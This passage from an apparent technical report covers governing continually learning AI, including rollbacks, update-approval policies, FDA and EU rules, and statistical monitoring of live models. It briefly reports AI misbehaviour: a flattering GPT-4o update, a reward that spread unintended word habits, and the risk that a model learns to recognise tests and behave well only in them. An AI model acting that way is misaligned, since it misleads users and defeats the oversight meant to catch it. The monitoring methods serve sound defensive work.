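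*Memory in Large Language Models* recommends starting with low-risk uses and widening from there, with thresholds that trigger a rollback automatically.

This limits early damage, but finding no problems among people who want help with spreadsheets is no evidence that the update is safe for people who want advice on a divorce. For agents that can change records or spend money, Lonkar suggests running the candidate in the background, where its proposed actions have no effect, or requiring a person to approve each action.

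A one-day stage also can't reveal slow harms such as dependence, however many users it includes. The full rollout of the GPT-4o update took about a day. Keeping the update to 1% of users over the weekend would still have exposed about 5 million weekly users, probably enough to prompt public complaints, and would have spared the other 99%.

### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback can fail for ordinary technical reasons. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body, and introduced faults such as sensor noise after the upgrades were activated. It reports that about 80% of rollbacks succeeded. The figure may not carry over to chatbots, but it is a good reason to rehearse rollbacks.

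Restoring the old weights may not restore the old behaviour either. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) points out that behaviour depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and on the settings for generating text. The system prompt, tools and memory format matter too. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) advises giving weights, search indexes and memory logs separate version numbers and recording which versions ran together. The operator can then restore a combination that has passed the tests. That combination must also be good enough to keep, and GG arguably was not.

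Even a perfect rollback changes only what the system does next. Several effects of the bad version remain:

- **Logged data.** The ratings and conversations from those days are still in the store that feeds the next round of training. If training uses the last 30 days and the bad version ran for four, it produced about 13% of the data, and probably a larger share of the answers that users liked.
- **Memories.** Notes that the system wrote under the bad version stay in users' stores, and the operator has to restore those separately.
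- **Later models.** OpenAI trains its models partly on example answers written by existing models, so a flattering answer can become a model answer for a successor.
- **Outside effects.** An agent may have sent a message, made a payment or deleted a file. In a survey of agents with lasting memory, *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that undoing outside effects is rarer still.
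- **People.** A user who quit a job on a chatbot's encouragement doesn't get it back when the old weights return.

The operator can prepare for the first three by labelling every conversation, rating, memory and generated training example with the version that produced it. After a rollback, staff can exclude the bad version's data from training. They should keep some of it for testing, since the conversations that users complained about are useful in the regression set. The labels also matter for replay tests, because a candidate that continues a conversation full of flattery may imitate the earlier answers.

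When updates are frequent, several later versions may have inherited a fault before anyone notices it, so going back one version may not remove it. The team has to find the last version from before the fault, restore it, and exclude the data from every version since.

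## Approving a long series of updates

A rollback works when an operator can find the update that caused the damage, but sometimes no single update did. Suppose each update lowers the share of harmful requests that a model refuses by 1% of its previous value, a change far too small for an ordinary release test to detect. After 69 updates, the share is 0.99⁶⁹, or about half, of what it was. At Composer's pace of one release every five hours, that takes about two weeks.

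Mistakes in testing add up too. If a test wrongly passes 5% of harmful updates, an operator who tests 50 harmful updates will approve 2.5 of them on average, and has a 92% chance of approving at least one. Most real updates are presumably harmless, so wrong approvals would accumulate more slowly. If one update in ten is harmful, the operator would reach an average of 2.5 wrong approvals after 500 updates, which would take about three and a half months at Composer's pace.

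Newer versions often turn out worse. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness and found 19 regressions among 40 changes. The average change, up or down, was 8 percentage points. Those were separate releases, whereas *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) repeatedly updated a single Llama model with 8 billion weights on a stream of 10,000 documents. Performance rose at first, then fell as the updates accumulated. The paper's alternative is to store the weight change that each document would cause and temporarily apply only the relevant changes for each question. This keeps updates from accumulating in the weights, and performance kept improving as more changes were stored. However, the experiment measured knowledge, and nobody has shown that safety behaves the same way.

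### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a harmless case of drift. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

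A bigger rise in creature words with GPT-5.4 led OpenAI to investigate a second time. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality that was instructed to use playful language. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI then compared answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with the words.

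The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Because OpenAI reuses models' answers as training examples, the habit could also pass to later models without the original reward. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

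In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. So OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding tool.

OpenAI trained these new models with its own rewards, so this wasn't strictly continual learning. But a system that learns from users could drift in the same way if its reward slightly favored something unintended and it trained on its own answers. The goblins' return in GPT-5.5 also shows that fixing the cause doesn't help versions already in training. Goblins were easy to count once someone thought of searching for the word, but no word search would have revealed that a model had become slightly readier to accept users'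 excuses.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug regulators have known about a similar problem for longer. A company can sometimes win approval for a drug by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug only has to come close to the previous one, the standard can gradually fall. Statisticians call this bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether it could happen to diagnostic software, which is much easier to change than a drug.

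One example is ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It caught 87% of the blockages (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89% of the scans without one (its specificity). In the simulations, an update counted as acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improved. The researchers compared six policies for approving updates. In one simulation, the proposed updates got steadily worse, and in another they alternately got better and worse.

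| Policy | Version an update is tested against | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | None, all updates approved | Close to guessing | 71.1% |
| Reset | Latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | First version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | Every approved version | 77.7% | 79.9% |

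In the steady decline, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable compared with the one before, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. The Reset policy approved about nine such updates and lost about 7 points on each measure.

The Baseline policy failed in the other simulation. The proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Since the first version had a sensitivity of only about 70%, a version that had lost most of the later gains could still beat it. Testing against the first version therefore protects the original level of performance but doesn't preserve later gains.

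BAC stands for "bad approval count". An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent rounds. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 over 15 rounds. The limit works as a budget. Each test uses an amount equal to its permitted error rate, and that amount becomes available again once the test has left the window. If the budget is spread evenly over 15 tests, each has a permitted error rate of about 1.3%. With an endless window, the budget would never recover, and the policy would eventually approve almost nothing.

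The policy tests an update against each approved version in turn, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. To be approved, a bad update must pass the first comparison it should fail, so the chance of a wrong approval is no higher than the error rate of that one comparison. Testing against more versions does not raise this limit.

BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", tolerates more mistakes while the software is improving. It divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks, which are approved versions judged better than the previous benchmark. It also limits the share of benchmarks that were wrongly judged better. Dividing by the number of approvals would be easier, but a company could then make its mistakes look rarer by switching back and forth between two equivalent versions.

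The stricter policies delay good updates. When every proposal improved both measures by 4%, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% with BAC and 75.7% with BABR, compared with 79.0% when every proposal was approved. All three policies finished at about 80%. The delay is probably worth accepting in exchange for a safety limit.

These results assume a constant patient population. The researchers also simulated a population that changed so much that different versions were best at different times. In that simulation, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while a model that was never updated reached 77.3%. Feng and colleagues warn that no automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. They suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years and let the policy handle the updates in between. At Composer's pace, two years would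 mean about 3,500 releases, so the operator of such a system should schedule these reviews by number of updates instead of by date.

The simulations also test each update on new data, which is often expensive. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) reuse one test set but tell the developers only whether each update passed, which makes it hard to fit later updates to that set. Even so, the next proposal can depend on every earlier result, so ten rounds allow 1,023 possible tests. Dividing a 5% chance of error equally among them would allow each test a chance of only about 0.005%, too strict a limit to approve most good updates. Their method instead passes an approved update's share of the 5% on to later tests and allows for the similarity between successive versions. In their analyses, it kept errors under control and approved substantially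 more good updates. A chatbot's operator could likewise reserve a set of safety prompts and tell the training team only whether each update passed, though the team would need other prompts to find out what went wrong.

### Approving updates when users change

In later work, Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, allows the population to change by a limited amount at each step. The method runs several approval policies side by side and gives each a weight *w*, which it adjusts after every round:

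*w* ← *w* · e^(−λ · loss).

The loss measures how badly the policy's approved versions performed in that round. With λ at 1.6, about the value in the simulations, if one policy's loss is 0.1 higher than another's in every round, its weight relative to the other falls by about 15% each round and 80% after ten. The software can also abstain for a fixed penalty, for instance by leaving the decision to a doctor, and one of the policies always abstains. Feng proves that the average loss stays below the penalty for abstaining plus a chosen margin. In the simulations that margin was 60% of the penalty, so the guarantee is fairly loose.

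Feng tested the method on ten years of intensive-care records from more than 40,000 patients, using a model that predicted deaths in hospital. An unchanged model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Feng's method averaged about 0.08, while blindly approving every quarterly update averaged 0.075. On Yelp reviews, an unchanged model's average error in predicting star ratings rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over a decade, and Feng's method did almost as well as the best single policy.

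A chatbot could abstain by passing a request to a person or to the reference version. But the method also needs the correct answer for every case it samples. A chatbot's operator rarely learns whether advice about a marriage was good, whereas a hospital soon knows if a patient survived.

### Comparing with a fixed reference version

The simulations support comparing every update with the version in use, to protect recent improvements, and with a fixed reference, to reveal slow drift. *RADE*'s drift statistic, the share of requests whose outcome changes, compares only consecutive versions. If each of 50 updates changes the outcome of 0.5% of requests, the total change from the original could be anything up to 25%, depending on how many of the changes cancel out. A direct comparison with the reference measures the total change.

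Comparing each update with every approved version, as BAC does, would be impractical for a system with 1,752 releases a year. An operator could instead compare each update with the original reference and with the best version so far on each safety measure. Part of that best version's score is probably luck, so the operator would need to retest it on fresh prompts before comparing later versions with it.

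Eventually the operator may have to replace the reference, perhaps because it can't use a new tool. If the latest version simply becomes the new reference, all the drift so far becomes acceptable. Lonkar therefore requires a bridge test, which compares the new reference with the old one and allows only a stated loss. The total loss since the original is then at most

ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K,

where ε is the permitted loss relative to the current reference and each ρ is the loss permitted at one of the *K* replacements. If ε is 2 points and each ρ is 1 point, a version released after four replacements can be at most 6 points worse than the original. Replacing the reference after each of 50 updates would allow a loss of 52 points.

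Each bound holds only if the tests behind it are right, so Lonkar also limits the chance of any error in the whole series. The permitted chance of error for the *j*th test shrinks in proportion to 1/*j*², which keeps the sum finite however long the series runs. If the total permitted chance of error is 5% and there are two measures, the 50th test needs about 2.6 times as many prompts as the first for the same precision, and the 1,752nd needs about four times as many. Bridge tests and rejected candidates also count towards the series. The growth in prompts is modest, and needing fresh ones each time would probably be a greater burden for an operator that updates often.

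### When the evidence expires

Lonkar's sum also assumes that the test measures the same thing throughout. In a live product, users start asking about new subjects, and a test set that represented their questions a year ago may no longer do so. But if the operator changes the test set along with the model, a better score might come from an easier test.

Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, separate these causes by running the old model on the new test set too. The authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. If *S*(*M* | *D*) is the score of model *M* on test set *D*, they define

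learning = *S*(new model | new set) − *S*(old model | new set),

potential = *S*(old model | old set) − *S*(old model | new set).

The change in the reported score equals learning minus potential. If the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 but the old model also scores 0.8 on the new test set, learning is zero and the whole gain comes from an easier test. In a simulation with X-ray images and a rapidly changing mix of patients, the software's best score came when the test set was easiest.

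Their third measure, retention, is the new model's average score on earlier test sets, with each set counting about 61% as much as the next more recent one. Discounting older sets makes sense for images from a scanner that hospitals are phasing out. It is less suitable for safety limits, since a request for help with a poisoning is as dangerous as it was three years ago. An operator should keep safety tests at full weight and retire only those whose subject has become obsolete.

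Many operators build on another company's model, and *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a new version of that model invalidates the reference baseline with which a monitor compares an agent's behaviour. The paper's remedy is to suspend the agent, discard the old baseline, and reinstate the agent only after fresh validation. This is strict, but keeping the old baseline could produce false alarms or false reassurance.

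The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that a safety evaluation of a learning system has a half-life, and argues that evaluators should state how long their results remain valid. It also proposes limits on how far a system may move from its tested state before it is automatically re-evaluated. For example, results might expire after 100 updates or 30 days, or once 2% of outcomes differ from those of the reference version, though nobody has established the right numbers.

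With more frequent testing, a system may learn to recognise tests and behave well only in them if the test conversations enter the data it learns from. The operator should therefore keep those conversations out of training and stored memory.

### Testing the paths that learning could take

None of these procedures works when each user's copy learns separately. If a million users had personal memories that changed daily, the operator would have to approve a million updates a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying in advance where such learning could lead.

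Before release, evaluators would put many copies of the system into a sandbox, a closed test environment, and let each copy learn over many sessions. Some copies would receive prepared inputs, including attacks. Others would talk to simulated users who react to their answers, or choose their own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning and test each copy's abilities and behaviour. The results would show how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour and how much effort an attacker would need to cause it. Evaluators could also use the results to train a model that predicts how a released copy will change.

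The simulation in which a customer-service agent suddenly became unsafe after 60 rounds was one such path. Estimating how common the problem is would take many more. If 300 simulated paths all end well, an operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar paths end badly. With a million users, that could still mean up to 10,000 bad outcomes. This estimate holds only if the simulated users resemble the real ones.

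Pacchiardi and colleagues see two deeper obstacles. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting. If each update enlarges the difference between two copies by 20%, a difference of one part in a thousand grows to a complete one after 38 updates. Two users with nearly identical histories could then end up with very different assistants, and a sandbox run would be of little use for predicting how either would behave.

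The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and tends to keep. The property manager's assistant might settle into always asking before it pays a bill or into never asking, with its own notes reinforcing whichever habit came first. If all the simulated managers reply carefully, the sandbox may never produce the habit of not asking. Good runs therefore can't rule out a bad attractor, however many there are, although a single bad run proves that one exists.

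Nobody knows how serious these obstacles are for real products. The proposal is a position paper without experiments, and Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that it might be impossible to evaluate general-purpose learning systems this way. To find out, they recommend starting with today's memory features. They also want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict. For example, if each update shrank the differences between two copies by 20%, even the largest possible difference would fall below a thousandth of its original size after 31 updates. Other options are to limit how much experience a copy can accumulate, or to pause its learning when predictions become unreliable. Limiting experience is probably the simplest of these for an operator, because it keeps each copy close to a state that someone has tested.

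### What the law requires

Medical device law has gone furthest in dealing with planned changes to AI. The FDA traditionally approved software in a locked form and reviewed later changes separately. A manufacturer using a predetermined change control plan describes future changes in its original application. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new marketing application, though some other changes still require one.

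The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance isn't legally enforceable in itself. A plan for ContaCT might allow yearly retraining on scans from more hospitals if sensitivity on new scans stays within one percentage point of the authorised version's. Such a plan prevents bio-creep only if it names a fixed version to compare updates against.

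Generative systems are harder to fit into such plans because they can change in ways that nobody would think to list, as ChatGPT did with goblins. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with questions about how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

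The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning, but they apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. A hiring system could create such a loop if it learned only from the people it had recommended, because it would have no data on how the rejected applicants would have performed.

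Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, a change to the system or its performance doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Many small permitted changes could together push performance outside the documented range, and the provider needs a fixed reference to notice this. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) states that most medical AI is high-risk under the Act and must also meet the EU's medical device rules.

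Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in already regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The consolidated text gives the dates now in force.

Most chatbots and coding assistants fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act and California's SB 53 have separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which they identify partly by the computing power used in training. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) argues that this measure becomes less reliable if models gain abilities through use.

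Liability also becomes less clear. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through daily use. The agent caused the change but is the least able of the three to detect or prevent it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends keeping a log of what the system learned and when, which would at least help a court establish where the fault arose.

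## Monitoring the live system between updates

A court can use a log to establish when a system learned something harmful, but only after someone has noticed the harm. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model.

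A monitor checks what users are actually receiving. It has four parts:

1. **Sampling.** The operator picks live responses at random, for example 1% of them. Complaints are useful leads, but they can't show how common a fault is, because most users never complain.
2. **Scoring.** A person or an automated judge, usually another language model, compares each sampled response with written rules. A response scores 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't.
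3. **An alarm rule.** A formula combines the scores so far into one number, and the alarm sounds when that number passes a threshold.
4. **An action.** The operator decides in advance what will follow an alarm, such as stopping the learning, taking away an agent's permission to make payments, or a rollback.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats monitoring a live system as a problem of statistical process control, the method factories use to detect when a machine has gone out of adjustment. The monitor has to show whether the system's behaviour has changed, rather than whether one answer is good.

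### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test works as an alarm rule for a single comparison, but repeating it makes a false alarm more likely. In each test, the operator compares the recent violation rate with the tested version's and raises the alarm if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. An operator who repeats the test at ten evenly spaced moments as the data grow has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and one who never stops testing will eventually get one.

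A rolling window, which keeps only the latest scores, is worse in the long run because each fresh window adds a nearly independent chance of error. If each window has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over 20 windows that don't overlap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, calls the rolling window the industry's default practice. When Li repeated the test after every new score, it raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67% of unchanged streams of summaries.

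The stopping rule for a staged rollout avoided this problem by fixing the number of responses in advance. Monitoring has no fixed end, so it needs a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results.

### Betting against the baseline

One such test works like a bet. Suppose the tested version breaks a rule in 0.1% of responses, and call this baseline *q*. The monitor starts with an imaginary £1 and, before each scored response, stakes part of its wealth on a violation. A score of *x* multiplies the wealth by

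1 + λ(*x* − *q*),

where λ sets the size of the stake and can't be negative or so large that the wealth drops below zero. If the true violation rate is *p*, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(*p* − *q*). This is at most 1 as long as *p* is no higher than *q*, so no choice of stakes makes money on average unless violations have become more common. Statisticians call the running wealth an e-process.

The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. For α = 0.001, that is £1,000. Suppose the monitor stops betting at that moment. If violations haven't risen, its average final wealth is still at most £1. But if the monitor had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching £1,000, that average would be above £1. So the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, no matter when the operator looks or stops, a result known as Ville's inequality.

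The stake can change over time if it depends only on earlier scores, and it should grow as violations exceed the baseline. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), which uses the same mathematics to detect the theft of a model's weights, gives the best fixed stake as

λ = (*r* − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)],

where *r* is the new rate. Nobody knows *r* in advance, so the paper's monitor estimates it from earlier rounds and stakes nothing while the estimate is below the baseline.

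If violations rise to 0.3%, the best λ is almost exactly 2. Each violation then triples the wealth, and each clean response reduces it by 0.2%. These multipliers are *r*/*q* and (1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*), the ratios of each score's probability at the new rate to its probability at the old one. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, explain that wealth based on such ratios grows faster on average, on a logarithmic scale, than any other e-process. Its average growth per response is

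*r* ln(*r*/*q*) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*)] ≈ 0.0013.

Since ln 1,000 is about 6.9, an ideal test needs about 6.9/0.0013 ≈ 5,300 scored responses to reach £1,000. Those responses would include about 16 violations, compared with the usual five. The number of responses needed can vary widely by chance, and about one run in ten will need more than 10,000. However, seven violations among the first 390 responses are enough to trigger an alarm. The operator should therefore score at most one response from each user, or a single persistent attacker could trigger it.

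A badly chosen stake delays the alarm. If violations only double, a stake designed for a tripling takes about 35,000 scored responses to raise the alarm, compared with 17,900 for the best stake. If the violation rate rises but stays below about 0.18%, the wealth tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. The operator can protect against this by splitting the initial £1 equally among three stakes and adding up the results. The total obeys the same inequality, and the split delays detecting a tripling by at most about 850 responses.

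Not every test that allows constant checking is this efficient. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a margin of error meant to hold after every response *n* at once:

√(ln(2 log₂(2*n*)/δ) / (2*n*)),

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With δ at 0.001, this margin takes about 1.3 million scored responses to shrink to 0.2 percentage points, the size of the rise in the example. It is so wide because it allows for the largest variance that a yes-or-no score can have, and rare violations vary far less.

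### How much harm comes before the alarm

Multiplying the rise in violations by the number of responses, as before, now gives the harm done before an ideal alarm goes off. The table assumes a baseline of 0.1%, an α of 0.001, and an operator who scores 1% of traffic.

| New violation rate | Responses scored | Responses served | Extra violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 17,900 | 1,790,000 | 1,790 |
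| 0.3% | 5,300 | 530,000 | 1,060 |
| 1% | 490 | 49,000 | 440 |

Scoring 10% of traffic cuts the figures in the last two columns tenfold, so a tripling of the violation rate would cause 106 extra violations before the alarm instead of 1,060. The smallest rise does the most harm before the alarm because, as the rise gets smaller, the number of responses needed to detect it grows faster than the rate of harm shrinks.

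Whether the alarm comes before the next update depends on how many responses the operator scores in each cycle. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%:

| Responses per cycle | Share scored | Scored per cycle | Typical time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | After about five cycles |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | About halfway through the first cycle |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | About halfway through the first cycle |
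| 1 million | 10% | 100,000 | After about 5% of the first cycle |

In the first row, five later versions may have inherited the fault before anyone notices it. To have about a 90% chance of catching a tripling before the next update, the operator must score roughly 10,000 responses per cycle, regardless of traffic. Li paid about 0.16 cents per score from a strong judge, so scoring 10,000 responses of similar length would cost about $16.

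The operator also has to decide what to do with the monitor's wealth at each update. If the monitor keeps betting through a long healthy period, it loses almost all of its wealth. After 10,000 healthy responses at a fixed stake of 2, it typically has about 1/8,000 of a pound left, and it then needs about 12,300 scored responses to detect a tripling, instead of 5,300.

Starting again with £1 at every release solves this. With 1,752 releases a year and an α of 0.001 for each, the operator should expect fewer than two false alarms a year. But restarting also discards weak evidence from earlier cycles. At 1,000 scored responses per cycle, the monitor would catch a tripling in only about 1% of cycles, even if the fault persisted for months.

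An operator with little traffic therefore needs another monitor that runs across updates and resets its wealth to £1 whenever it drops below that. This monitor will eventually give a false alarm, but a threshold of £1 million guarantees an average of at least a million scored responses between false alarms. Detecting a tripling takes about 10,600 scored responses, which is 11 cycles in the first row of the table, or just over two days at Composer's pace.

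Milder actions can follow at lower levels of wealth, since a mistake there costs less:

| Wealth | Chance of ever reaching it without a rise | Scored responses needed after a tripling | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | At most 5% | 2,300 | Score more of the traffic |
| £100 | At most 1% | 3,500 | Stop learning, narrow an agent's permissions |
| £1,000 | At most 0.1% | 5,300 | Roll back |

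Li's monitor takes the first of these actions automatically, scoring a larger share of responses as its wealth approaches the threshold. The inequality still holds because the share depends only on past scores. Stopping the learning should also be automatic, since users lose nothing and it prevents further versions from having the same fault while staff investigate.

### Judge errors, judge drift and new users

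All these figures assume that the judge scores every response correctly. Suppose instead that it catches 90% of violations but also flags 1% of harmless responses. It will then flag 1.09% of all responses before the rise and 1.27% after it, and an ideal test needs about 49,000 scores to tell these rates apart. If people check every flagged response and the test counts only confirmed violations, it needs about 5,900 scores. People then have to read only about 75 responses, which takes a few hours.

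*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the judge matters in a related task, stopping a single bad response while the model is still writing it. The paper's monitors caught nearly all harmful responses in one dataset using a judge trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in another using Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. On maths problems, a dedicated judge caught over 90% of wrong solutions. Monitoring the model's own confidence in each token, which needs no separate judge, caught only about half at the same rate of false alarms.

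Schirmer and colleagues also found that a simple threshold on the judge's score stopped wrong solutions earlier than tests that accumulate evidence, although those tests caught more wrong solutions on the maths problems. A threshold is therefore suitable for blocking individual responses, but the operator still needs the betting test to tell whether an update has made bad responses more common.

A judge can also change. If its supplier releases a new version, scores may fall while the monitored system stays the same. The operator might then roll back a working product, or dismiss a real fault as a quirk of the judge. Li's remedy is to have the current judge keep rescoring a fixed set of answers, called anchors, that people have already scored. A separate betting test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. Changes in the product can't affect old answers, so a shift in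 the gap must come from the judge. If both tests raise alarms close together, Li's rule is to attribute them to the judge, because a faulty judge makes the alarm about the product meaningless.

Li tested this method with 200 anchors, rescoring one for every five live items. When a newer, slightly more lenient model replaced the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the product. This was the easier case, though, because the main test checked only for falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them.

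Li then made the judge stricter by changing its instructions. With the widest allowance for late anchor alarms, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and all 120 on summaries. It failed badly with too few anchors. In a test that artificially shifted the judge's scores, with 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes to the product when they affected only the judge. An operator who scores more live traffic to get faster alarms must therefore also rescore anchors more often.

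New users can also raise the violation rate, for example by asking about riskier subjects. As in a staged rollout, the operator can separate the causes by keeping a random comparison group on the reference version and scoring equal numbers of responses from both versions. If the two versions are equally safe, the next violation is equally likely to come from either, so the monitor can bet on which. If the new version's rate is three times as high, the best bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 when the violation comes from the new version and by 0.5 when it comes from the reference. Reaching £1,000 takes about 53 violations, or 13,200 scored responses from each version. That is five times as many scores in total as the simple test needs, but a change in users can no longer explain the alarm.

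### Narrow harms behind a stable average

Averages over subjects can hide harm just as averages over users can. Suppose the rate triples only on requests about medicines, which make up 2% of traffic. The overall rate rises from 0.1% to 0.104%, and a test on all responses needs nearly nine million scores to detect the change. Separate tests for each of 20 subjects would detect it with far fewer. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 0.001, each test's threshold must rise from £1,000 to £20,000, which raises the number of scores needed from 5,300 to about 7,600. Those scores must all come from requests about medicines, so the operator should score more responses on rare, dangerous subjects.

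Li found the same effect in an experiment where quality fell slightly on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same amount of scoring.

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on real online comments to recognise toxic ones, then tested it on newer comments from 2017. They compared the two periods using several measures, each with its own alarm threshold.

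| Measure | Change | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of all comments | 0.0775 | 0.30 | No |
| Classifier's average uncertainty | +0.0065 | 0.03 | No |
| Average predicted chance of toxicity | −0.0007 | 0.03 | No |
| Share of comments attacking people's identity | +3.25 points | 0.5 points | Yes |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | +1.23 points | 0.5 points | Yes |

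The wording of the comments had hardly changed overall, but attacks on people's identity had become more common and the classifier was missing more toxic comments. Its outputs showed no sign of this.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the overall measure, because the researchers chose the thresholds. Even when they switched to a dataset of hate speech written to fool classifiers, the wording measure reached only 0.28 and raised no alarm, although the share of missed toxic comments rose by 13 points. A threshold of 0.05 would have caught both changes. But an alarm based on wording alone wouldn't show whether anything harmful had happened, and harmless changes, such as people starting to discuss a new film, would set it off too.

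Missed toxic comments are the most useful measure but the hardest to get in a live system, because someone has to find out which comments were really toxic. Xin and colleagues suggest delayed human reviews or disagreement between models as substitutes. Their system responds to an alarm by training the classifier on 800 selected recent comments. That makes sense when users have changed and the classifier hasn't, but if learning caused the fault, more learning from the same source could make it worse.

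### Adapting models without labels

Sometimes nobody can score the responses. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that continually adjust their own weights to new images without learning the correct answers. Its monitoring test compares the average error of all the successive versions of a model with the original model's error. It raises an alarm when the lowest plausible value of the average exceeds the highest plausible value of the original error by more than a set tolerance.

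Without correct answers, the monitor has to estimate errors from the model's uncertainty. Suppose that on old, labelled images, 6% of all predictions were uncertain but correct. If 30% of predictions on new images are uncertain, the monitor subtracts the 6% and estimates that at least 24% are wrong. This holds only if the share of predictions that are uncertain but correct has risen by no more than the total share that are confident but wrong. To keep the estimate useful, the monitor recalculates what counts as "uncertain" for each new version of the model, using 1,000 labelled images.

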